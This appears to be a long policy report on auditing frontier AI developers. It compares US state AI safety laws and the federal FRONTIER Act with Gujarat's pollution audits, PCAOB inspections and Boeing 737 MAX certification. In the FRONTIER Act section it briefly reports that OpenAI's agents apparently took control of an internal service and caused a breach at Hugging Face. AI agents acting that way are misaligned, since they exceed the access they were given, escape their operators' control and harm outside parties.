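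The auditor must describe any material departures from the requirements and recommend improvements, but neither the audit section nor the penalty section requires the company to adopt them. If the report shows that the company broke its framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A bad report has no automatic consequences and does not give any official the power to suspend the model.

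These sums are small for the companies. A penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and for a company with $20 billion in revenue it is 0.005%. The EU can fine the same company up to 3% of its annual revenue. A public report that a developer had ignored its own safety rules could do more damage than the penalty, if the redactions left enough for readers to understand it.

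Firm B would pass this audit because it had a framework, tested on time and stayed below its limit. An auditor might recommend a lower limit, but the recommendations required by law concern how to comply with the section, and Firm B already complies. The audit is valuable because it can expose a company that breaks its promises, but it does not require the company to promise more.

### California's verifiers and auditors

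Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026 to organise the market for AI audits. Neither bill requires a frontier developer to be audited.

SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organisations", private bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria and procedures for designating them. It must consider applicants' expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. It must also develop procedures for suspending or removing verifiers for reasons such as misleading reports or poor cybersecurity.

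Verifiers may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but the fee cannot depend on the findings. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know how the systems work, but their employers have an interest in criteria that lead to lenient verifiers. Including competitors may prevent one company from shaping the criteria to suit itself, though it offers less protection against preferences the companies share.

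A developer's main reason to volunteer for a verifier's audit may be that it could help in a lawsuit. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit performed to a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant evidence but does not decide the case, so the victim can still argue that the audit was poor or the system dangerous.

Earlier drafts of the bill would have created a more powerful structure. The 2025 version concerned "multistakeholder regulatory organisations", which BillTrack50's automated summary, *CA SB813* (2025), describes as private bodies that the attorney general would designate to set standards and certify models. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) records that the January 2026 draft proposed a state AI Standards and Safety Commission. The signed law contains neither. The bill's sponsor calls the result a "voluntary flexible framework"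 in a press release from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney.

AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with California law must first join a public register. Auditors must give the state their qualifications and methods, but the law does not require them to pass an examination, and registration is not an endorsement. A registered auditor has therefore had to demonstrate less than a designated verification organisation.

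The register comes with useful rules, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out. Auditors may not assess their own work or have interests that would impair their independence. They may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the subject being audited. They must also disclose gaps in the evidence and access they were given, which would help a reader judge an audit that found no problems. But the report goes to the company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. Licensed accountants can meet several of the auditors' duties by following their profession's standards.

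If someone reports an auditor for misconduct, the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond, and refer the case to the attorney general. Complaints about licensed accountants go to the state's accountancy board.

The legislature weakened one protection in the bill. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The signed law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, so an auditor could finish a favourable report on a company and apply to work there the next day. The legislature also delayed the start from 2027 to 2029, almost 28 months after Newsom signed the law. In 2025 the Government Operations Agency estimated that running an earlier version would cost $5–10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405*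 (2025).

Illinois's audit duty begins on the day California's criteria for verifiers are due, and a year before California's register opens. Illinois developers will therefore probably have to choose their first auditors before California has designated many, if any, organisations to guide their choice.

### The five laws and the record so far

| Law | Rule-setter | Verifier | Sanction | Start |
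|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Legislature sets the topics; developer sets its own limits | No outside audit required; state reviews incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | As in California, but a state office can add reporting rules | No outside audit required; state office reviews incident reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 |
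| SB 315, Illinois | Legislature sets the topics; developer sets its own limits | Auditor hired by the developer | As in New York | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| SB 813, California | State agency sets criteria for verifiers | Designated private organisations, which developers may choose to use | Verifier can lose its designation | 1 January 2027; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
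| AB 1405, California | Legislature sets rules for auditors; state agency can add to them | Registered auditors; state agency investigates complaints about them | Removal from the register; referral to the attorney general | Register and ban on unregistered audits by 1 January 2029 |

The disclosure statements in New York and Illinois identify a large developer, its main owners and its contacts. Developers must also share the cost of administering the laws, which gives the new offices funding without letting a company choose who supervises it. Congress could override all these laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it.

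Of the five, only SB 53 was in force by early December 2026, so any penalties or mandatory incident reports before then would have been under that law. A lawsuit by the attorney general would normally be public, but incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law. Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary for the legislature and the governor. The summary will anonymise and combine the incidents, so readers may still be unable to tell whether OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach.

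## When firms pay or employ their own inspectors: Gujarat's factories and the Boeing 737 MAX

Illinois will let each large AI developer choose and pay its own auditor. The Indian state of Gujarat adopted a similar arrangement in 1996, after government inspections had failed to enforce legal pollution limits. Its High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that tested whether those auditors told the truth and whether different incentives would make them more honest.

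Under the ordinary system, an auditor visited a plant for about a day in each of three seasons. The auditor measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Unlike Illinois, Gujarat made auditors obtain a state certificate, which they had to renew every two years and could lose for filing false reports. No audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row.

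These safeguards did not work well. Plants reported paying about $480 for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around $800. At $480, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. An auditor known for leniency could expect more customers and save money by skipping the laboratory tests. The regulator distrusted the reports so much that it barely reviewed them.

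### Changing who chose and paid the auditor

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a reformed system for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left the other 240 in the ordinary one. The reforms had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
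- Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 50% more per audit than the least accurate quarter.

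Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to plants in the ordinary system. The researchers could then compare the auditors' figures with independent measurements under both sets of rules.

### Why so many plants just passed

The legal limit for suspended particulate matter, the dust and soot in chimney gas, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Ordinary auditors reported readings between 112.5 and 150, the top quarter of the permitted range, for 73% of plants.

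The back-checks put only 19% of plants in the range where that cluster appeared, and found 59% above the limit, compared with 7% in the auditors' reports. The cluster could have had an innocent explanation if plants had saved money by cutting pollution only as far as the law required, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level that most plants could just meet. In either case, the back-checks would have found roughly the same cluster.

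Auditors had a reason to choose numbers just below the limit, because a dirty plant that passes narrowly attracts less attention than one that suddenly appears spotless. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, perhaps because recording a narrow pass was cheaper than properly documenting a very low reading.

| Near the end of the second year | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
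|---|---|---|
| Plants that auditors placed just below the dust limit | 73% | 39% |
| Plants that back-checks placed there | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of passing readings in audits over back-checks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The reforms therefore removed about 80% of the false passes, though auditors still reported too many plants just below the dust limit. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in 2010, and comparing each firm's reports under the two systems gave much the same result. The same firms reported more truthfully when their client could not dismiss them and someone might check their work, so the improvement did not come simply from honest auditors replacing dishonest ones.

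Pollution also fell at the reformed plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary system made the estimate larger. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the average reduction was 0.11 standard deviations. They had good evidence, however, that the extreme readings were real.

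Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The way the regulator enforced the limits probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant slightly exceeded a limit, but in more than 70% of cases above ten times the limit. Plants cleaned up where an honest report was likely to lead to a severe penalty. Illinois's small fines may give AI developers much less reason to respond to a bad report.

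### Which reform did the work

The experiment cannot show how much each reform contributed, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. Some evidence suggests that accuracy pay helped. Auditors' readings at the reformed plants jumped when it began, even though pollution there had been falling. But every auditor in the reformed group became eligible at the start of the second year, so something else that happened then could have caused part of the jump.

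Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depended on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could accept a higher fee and still invent the readings. If back-checks were the only change, the auditor would still want to please the client that decided whether to rehire it. The Gujarat study suggests that banning fees that depend on the audit's result, as recent AI bills and the Illinois and California laws do, will achieve little if the company can still replace an auditor it finds too strict.

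Studies of credit ratings have found similar results. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. In another study they cite, an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt more accurately than the team closer to the business side. A reputation for accuracy can counteract these pressures, especially where a few large auditors dominate, but Duflo and colleagues doubt, based on American experience, that it is enough without a regulator.

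The Gujarat reforms would be harder to apply to AI because paying for accuracy requires an agreed correct answer. Two competent laboratories that test the same chimney a few days apart should get similar numbers, but competent AI evaluators might disagree about whether a model gives "substantial" help with a weapon. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants with about seven pollutants each, enough for false reports to form a visible pattern, which would be harder to see with so few frontier developers.

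Part of an AI audit does resemble measuring a chimney. A second team can check whether a company ran the test it promised, which version of the model it used and what score it recorded. Random back-checks could cover those facts even while experts disagree about what score is safe. The way auditors are assigned would need some adjustment, because learning how a developer works takes months. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for industries where auditors must do a lot of work to understand each client.

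### Enron and the inspection of auditors

The United States tried a milder reform after the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose auditor had approved misleading accounts. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but in 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect a sample of the auditors' work and publish the results. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, used the fact that inspections reached different auditors at different times to study their effect. They found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news after oversight began, which suggests that they trusted the figures more. The paper discloses that two of the three researchers held advisory or research posts at the board. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* compared auditors of foreign companies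 listed in the United States. Those open to the board's inspectors did better audits than those whose governments kept the inspectors out, although the countries may have differed in other ways.

Inspectors need oversight too. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026), the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits by the four largest firms that it inspected in 2023, 20% in 2024 and only 8% in 2025. Better auditing could explain the fall, but so could more lenient inspection. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the board, had replaced most of its members, and it cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4% (SEC, 2026). The new chairman had spent forty years at one of the four firms (SEC biographical notes, 2026), which gives him both expertise and old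 ties. The blog post suggests that the board or the commission removed some findings, but calls this speculation because the law keeps the process secret.

### Boeing employees who represent the regulator

Gujarat's auditors at least worked for firms separate from the factories they audited, but Boeing employs the people who certify its aircraft for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator.

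The arrangement is called an Organization Designation Authorization. The FAA writes the safety standards and decides which certification tasks to delegate to a unit inside the company. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the aviation blog View from the Wing, explains that Boeing's other engineers supply evidence to the unit, which decides whether an aircraft complies. Members of the unit legally represent the FAA while Boeing employs and pays them. The FAA (2026) calls the unit "an independent group within the company", but Boeing's managers control its members' careers. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

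A type certificate confirms that an aircraft's design meets the rules, while an airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The fault that led to the 737 MAX crashes was in the design.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could automatically push the nose down if a sensor indicated it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, so one faulty sensor could set it off repeatedly. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA.

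### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The FAA knew about MCAS, which Boeing first described as software for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds and let it move the tail much further. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about this change, but key certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not.

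The training staff agreed that Boeing could leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and did not require pilots to train in a simulator. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the staff about the software. The company had promised airlines that pilots of earlier 737s could move to the MAX without expensive simulator sessions, so an accurate description of MCAS threatened one of the aircraft's main selling points.

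The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that Lion Air flight 610 crashed 13 minutes after take-off in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and that Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after six minutes in March 2019, killing 157. In both cases, a false sensor reading had activated MCAS.

The FAA also made mistakes that delegation does not explain. After the first crash, the agency's analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA told pilots how to respond to a malfunction and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It already had the relevant information and full authority to ground the MAX, but it did so only after the second crash.

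### What the inquiries found

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, identified five main causes: pressure to keep production on schedule, faulty technical assumptions, a culture of concealment, conflicts of interest among the Boeing employees who represented the FAA, and Boeing's influence over the agency. The committee's press release, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient".

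Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But other inquiries supported much of its account of the FAA. A 2019 international review by aviation authorities found that information about MCAS had reached separate groups within the agency in fragments, which made the danger hard to recognise.

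An outside inspector with the same incomplete information might have done no better, because even if the FAA had employed every member of Boeing's unit, it would still have depended on the company to describe its software truthfully. But a government employee who learned of the simulator result would have had much less reason to keep quiet about it.

### Four hundred engineers and forty thousand

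Defenders of delegation argue that the FAA could not do this work alone. View from the Wing puts the number of certification engineers at the agency at roughly 400, and the number of engineers at Boeing at 40,000 to 45,000. Historically, the FAA assigned fewer than 100 of its engineers directly to Boeing. Boeing's engineers also know the aircraft in more detail than an outsider easily could.

The ratio exaggerates the difficulty, because the FAA does not need to repeat every calculation that Boeing makes. But it would still need far more staff to approve every routine change itself, and the delays might discourage manufacturers from making safety improvements. Having FAA staff sign every certificate would not guarantee safety either. In January 2024 a door-sized panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because of faulty work at the factory. FAA employees were then issuing the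 final certificate for every new MAX, but their inspection had not caught the fault.

The shortage of staff is a good reason to delegate routine work, but a weaker one to delegate judgements about new systems that can take control from a pilot, because that is where the company's assumptions most need an outside challenge. The FAA also has to keep enough experts to recognise which work is routine. The European Commission's small AI evaluation unit faces the same problem, so it needs to choose carefully which claims it tests itself.

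### The 2020 law

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020, 26 months after the first crash. The act has four provisions that respond directly to the failures over MCAS:

- The FAA must approve the individuals whom a manufacturer selects for its certification unit.
- Supervisors at companies that build large passenger aircraft may not interfere with the unit's work, and can face penalties if they do.
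- Manufacturers must give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the aircraft's controls without a command from the pilot.
- Before delegating approval of a critical design feature, the FAA must review the assumptions about how pilots will react.

The last two seem the most useful, because they deal with what the FAA failed to learn. The others give members of the unit some protection, but Boeing still pays them and decides their promotions. Proposals to regulate AI on the model of aviation would also have to decide how to divide the work between company staff and officials.

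### Giving the certificates back

The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. Boeing kept its authority over other certification work. The FAA took back the final check on each finished MAX and 787, but the fatal fault in the MAX had been in its design.

FAA officials tried to restore this power in August 2023. According to View from the Wing, the inspector general found that they had used no objective criteria, that problems in 737 inspections were increasing, and that the decision on the 787 rested on only three inspections. The Alaska Airlines accident five months later stopped the plan. The FAA also capped production of the MAX, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026).

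The FAA was more careful the next time it let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates. From 29 September 2025, the two issued them in alternate weeks for some aircraft. The FAA saw "comparable production quality findings" over eight months, and on 20 July 2026 it let Boeing resume issuing all airworthiness certificates for the MAX and the 787. The agency still inspects the factories. It had renewed Boeing's wider authorisation for three years in May 2025.

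Comparing company inspectors with government ones is a sensible test and provides much better evidence than three inspections. The comparison was still weaker than a back-check in Gujarat, where a second inspector measured the same chimney without warning. Boeing's staff knew which weeks were theirs and that good results would help the company regain its powers. The FAA's announcement also gave no figures. The comparison covered only how well Boeing built its aircraft, so it cannot show whether the company's employees would now challenge a dangerous design.

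## The FRONTIER Act and licensed private verifiers

Boeing's certification unit represents the government, but Boeing controls the careers of the unit's members. In a regulatory market, separate private companies would do the checking instead, and they would need a government licence to stay in business. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In July 2026 members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would create a version of this market for the largest AI developers.

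### How a regulatory market works

The government chooses an outcome, such as keeping the risk of a mass-casualty attack below a stated level. It then licenses several private verifiers and requires each developer to hire one. The verifiers choose their own tests and compete for clients. If a verifier's work proves inadequate, the government revokes its licence.

Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures and agencies lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into detailed rules, and that self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to voters. Under their scheme, the government still decides how much risk is acceptable, but companies that can afford the experts do the technical work.

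Competition could improve testing. If a thorough test for biological risks takes six weeks, a verifier that automates it and finishes in two can charge more, because its client can release a model a month earlier. Other verifiers have to improve their methods or lose business. Verifiers can also drop a test as soon as models learn to beat it, whereas an agency might have to amend a rule. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this approach, calls such verifiers independent verification organisations. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work".

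But a verifier can also finish in two weeks by testing less. If, for example, an assessment cost $3 million and each month of delay cost the developer $50 million, the developer would care much more about quick approval than about the fee, and would have little reason to ask how the verifier finished so quickly. Strict verifiers then lose clients to lenient ones, and must relax their standards or leave the market. Gujarat's auditors behaved much like this, even though the state could revoke their certificates.

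Revoking licences is supposed to remove the temptation. Leniency stops paying when:

yearly chance of losing the licence × value of the licence > yearly profit from leniency

If leniency earns a verifier an extra $4 million a year and its licence is worth $30 million in future profits, leniency is profitable unless the chance of losing the licence exceeds about 13% a year. A government that rarely examines verifiers' work will not create that much risk.

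The government also cannot rely on disasters to expose bad verifiers. For example, five developers might each have a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year under lenient verifiers, or 1% under strict ones. If the risks are independent, the chance of a year without a catastrophe is 86% with lenient verifiers and 95% with strict ones, so a quiet year is very little evidence of which kind the government has licensed. To find out, the government has to repeat some of the tests or pay someone else to do so.

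### Who the bill covers

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives with four colleagues on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. The bill (H.R. 9925) divides developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of those below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
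|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Has also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year to check compliance with it |
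| Very large | Has had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period | Retain a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

The top tier contains roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong.

The spending test covers only some of the well-funded start-ups that the state laws miss. A developer that had spent $5 billion on training and sold almost nothing would still not need a safety framework.

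*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, points out that officials could raise these thresholds but not lower them. Another part of the bill requires officials to account for more efficient training methods when they set the thresholds. The two provisions conflict, because greater efficiency is a reason to lower the computing threshold.

The bill defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the state laws do. Under the state laws, loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The bill has no such condition, so the Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified. OpenAI would have had to report it by 23 July at the latest, three days after concluding that its agents were probably responsible. An official could argue for an earlier deadline, because security staff had found at the start of July that agents had taken control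 of an internal service. But the report would have gone to the government in confidence, and the bill does not require a developer to warn the victim.

### What counts as safe enough

In the annual compliance audit, as in Illinois, an auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own framework. The bill's greatest advance on the state laws is that a licensed verifier must judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. A very large company that kept to a dangerously loose limit on help with biological weapons could therefore pass the audit but fail the verifier's assessment. The government would also have to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment.

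The verifier's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets this standard if its safeguards ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits a year but might cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes, but at 3% the expected loss is $30 billion and it fails. Nobody can yet estimate such a small probability accurately enough to tell 1% from 3%. The bill also does not specify how to value deaths or whether a developer's profits count as benefits. Two honest verifiers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a developer could hire the one whose method favored its model.

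The formula also permits a more useful model to be more dangerous. Regulators often weigh harms against benefits this way, but the people who would die in a catastrophe may not be the ones who gained from the model. In Hadfield and Clark's theory, the government decides how much danger to accept for a given benefit, whereas under the bill Congress would state a general principle and leave much of that decision to verifiers, unless officials narrowed it when they approved the verifiers' methods.

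### Getting and losing a licence

To get a licence, a verifier submits a plan that describes its tests, its staff's qualifications, how it will get developers to correct problems, and how it will keep its methods up to date. Officials must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.

They must revoke the licence if the verifier loses its independence, seriously departs from its plan or uses obsolete methods. They must also revoke it if models the verifier approved fail to meet the safety standard, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This exception is well designed because it gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems in writing.

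A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the commerce secretary, would license verifiers and write the detailed rules. The bill does not mention CAISI, the Commerce Department's existing testing office. The LessWrong post's main criticism is that the bill does little to create an office for the new official. The bill authorises no funds for supervising verifiers, and its registration fees cover only the cost of registration. This is a serious weakness because the threat of revoking a verifier's licence depends on having staff who can recognise a poor assessment.

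The developer selects the verifier. The bill does not stop the developer from replacing a strict verifier with a more lenient one, although the Under Secretary could probably restrict this by regulation. Compliance auditors may not accept fees that depend on their findings, but the bill leaves conflict-of-interest rules for licensed verifiers to the Under Secretary.

The small number of clients makes financial independence hard. Even a verifier that worked only for the five largest developers, and for all of them, would get an average of 20% of its fees from each, above the usual warning level of 10% or 15% in other professions. If several verifiers shared the five clients, as the theory requires, each verifier would depend even more on each of its clients.

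Verifiers' access to information would be better protected. A developer must let them see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems, and any security restrictions must be narrowly tailored. The verifier sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general can challenge redactions they consider excessive.

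The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings. These assessments are the nearest equivalent to Gujarat's back-checks. They could make revocation a real threat if the Under Secretary ordered them often and without warning, and chose the second verifier. The bill seems to allow these practices but doesn't require them.

### Immunity and the shortage of verifiers

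The bill would protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. A victim could sue only over death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct by the verifier.

Without some protection from liability, few organisations might enter the market, since a single catastrophe could cost a verifier far more than it would ever earn. But immunity this broad removes one of the main reasons for a verifier to be careful. A careless verifier would still risk losing its licence, but other people would bear the cost of its mistakes. Congress could instead cap a verifier's liability or require it to carry a fixed amount of insurance, so that it still had a financial reason to be careful.

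An opinion newsletter, *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, objects that a handful of licensed verifiers could become a bottleneck and delay new models as effectively as a ban. The bill reduces this risk by applying the duty only to the largest companies, and only after the Under Secretary has licensed a verifier with available capacity. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report on the market every year.

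The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, argues that private specialists have more capacity and expertise than the Commerce Department. That is plausible for day-to-day testing, but the department still needs enough expertise to judge the specialists. According to the newsletter, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants the government to review the most advanced models itself and has said outside audits alone are not enough. Government review would end the developer's power to choose its examiner, but it would require more public staff than the bill does.

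### From a bad report to a stopped model

A licensed verifier must report at least every six months, and more often if it thinks the risks require it. After a report that recommends corrections, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The verifier then has seven days to give its opinion on whether those steps are adequate, and the government gets the developer's response and the verifier's opinion within 30 days of the original report. If new evidence undermines an earlier finding, the verifier has seven days to send a supplementary report.

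The bill does not expressly require the developer to carry out the corrections. It allows fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for failing to retain a verifier, refusing it access or missing a report. One violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, or 1.8% of annual revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion. But the bill does not list inadequate safeguards among the violations that carry this penalty, so a developer could receive a damning assessment, reply on time that it planned modest changes, and continue as before without incurring this fine.

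Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more power to make companies close such gaps early. As introduced, the bill gives officials few powers between collecting reports and declaring an emergency.

If a verifier decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can also act without a referral. An emergency order could restrict the model's development, its release or its use inside the company, and would work as follows:

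1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and normally gives the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem. If there is no time, the order can come first.
2. The provisional order takes effect at once and lasts up to 45 days.
3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
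4. The secretary can then issue a final order, with written reasons, for up to 90 days. Renewing it requires a new finding based on current facts.

Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

This procedure is much clearer than the one Commerce used against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. The secretary would have to describe the danger, state the conditions for lifting the order, and send Congress a copy within three days. But a company could not ordinarily challenge a provisional order in court until a final order replaced it. The June restrictions lasted 18 days, so a similar order could begin and end without a judge examining the evidence. The secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so the public might again depend on a leak to learn about restrictions.

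Federal officials, including the president, would be able to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under this section. An administration could try to avoid this limit by giving another reason, such as controlling exports. It might also stretch the definition of an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill describes as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, that could include a danger that exists today but is unlikely to cause harm for years.

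### Anthropic's leaked draft

Anthropic also drafted a bill, which leaked in October 2026. Under the draft, developers would pay their evaluators, and imminent risks would have to be reported within 72 hours. The government could block a model only by meeting a high threshold in federal court.

The 72-hour deadline matches the one for verifiers in the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act then lets the commerce secretary stop the model before hearing the company's objections, while Anthropic's draft requires the government to persuade a judge first.

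The Fable 5 case is a good reason to involve a court. The government acted on a demonstration it did not publish, and according to Anthropic, the government's own testers later praised the model's safeguards. A judge is also harder for the White House to pressure than a cabinet secretary. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the change after the June order, but the argument does not depend on the company's motives.

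The high threshold is harder to defend. It would protect companies from weak accusations, but it would also protect a model whose danger was serious but uncertain, as is likely to be usual with a new capability. The developer would hold most of the evidence, and the government would have to build its case from what the developer and its paid evaluators had disclosed. Courts can issue temporary orders within days, so Congress could set a lower threshold for a short suspension and a higher one for a long ban. That would involve a judge early without requiring the government to prove its whole case before anyone had properly examined the model.

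Both bills raise the same problem by having developers pay for verification, and Gujarat's combination of assigned auditors, a common fund and back-checks could remedy it in either.

### What changed after the June draft

Obernolte and Trahan had released a much broader discussion draft on 4 June, the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which included measures on education, jobs and research. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explains that it might have had to go through as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it into 11 bills. The FRONTIER Act took over the main safety provisions but changed many of them. The details of the June draft below come from a *Section-by-Section Summary* by Lori Trahan's office, except for the frequency of audits, which Tech Times reported in *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections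 for Three Years* (2026).

| | June discussion draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a licensed verifier | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Only very large developers |
| Audits | Every six months, by a licensed verifier | Yearly compliance audit; separate verifier's report at least every six months for very large developers |
| Who licenses verifiers | CAISI, with $100 million a year authorised for 2027–2029 | A new Under Secretary, with no funds authorised |
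| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Ordinary penalties | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Emergency power to stop a model | No | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| Override of state laws | Laws on the development of AI models; ends after three years | Laws on three subjects; no end date |

The July bill is stronger than the June draft on incidents and emergencies, but it relies on an office with less certain funding and does not cover employees who might reveal that a company had misled its verifier. The two versions are easy to confuse. At a conference in Washington on 1 December, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia criticised the bill's three-year override of state laws, warning that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The three-year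 limit comes from the June draft; the July bill has no time limit, so his objection applies to it with more force.

### Which state laws would fall

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same matter. The FRONTIER Act would use preemption to bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) by Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws this provision targets.

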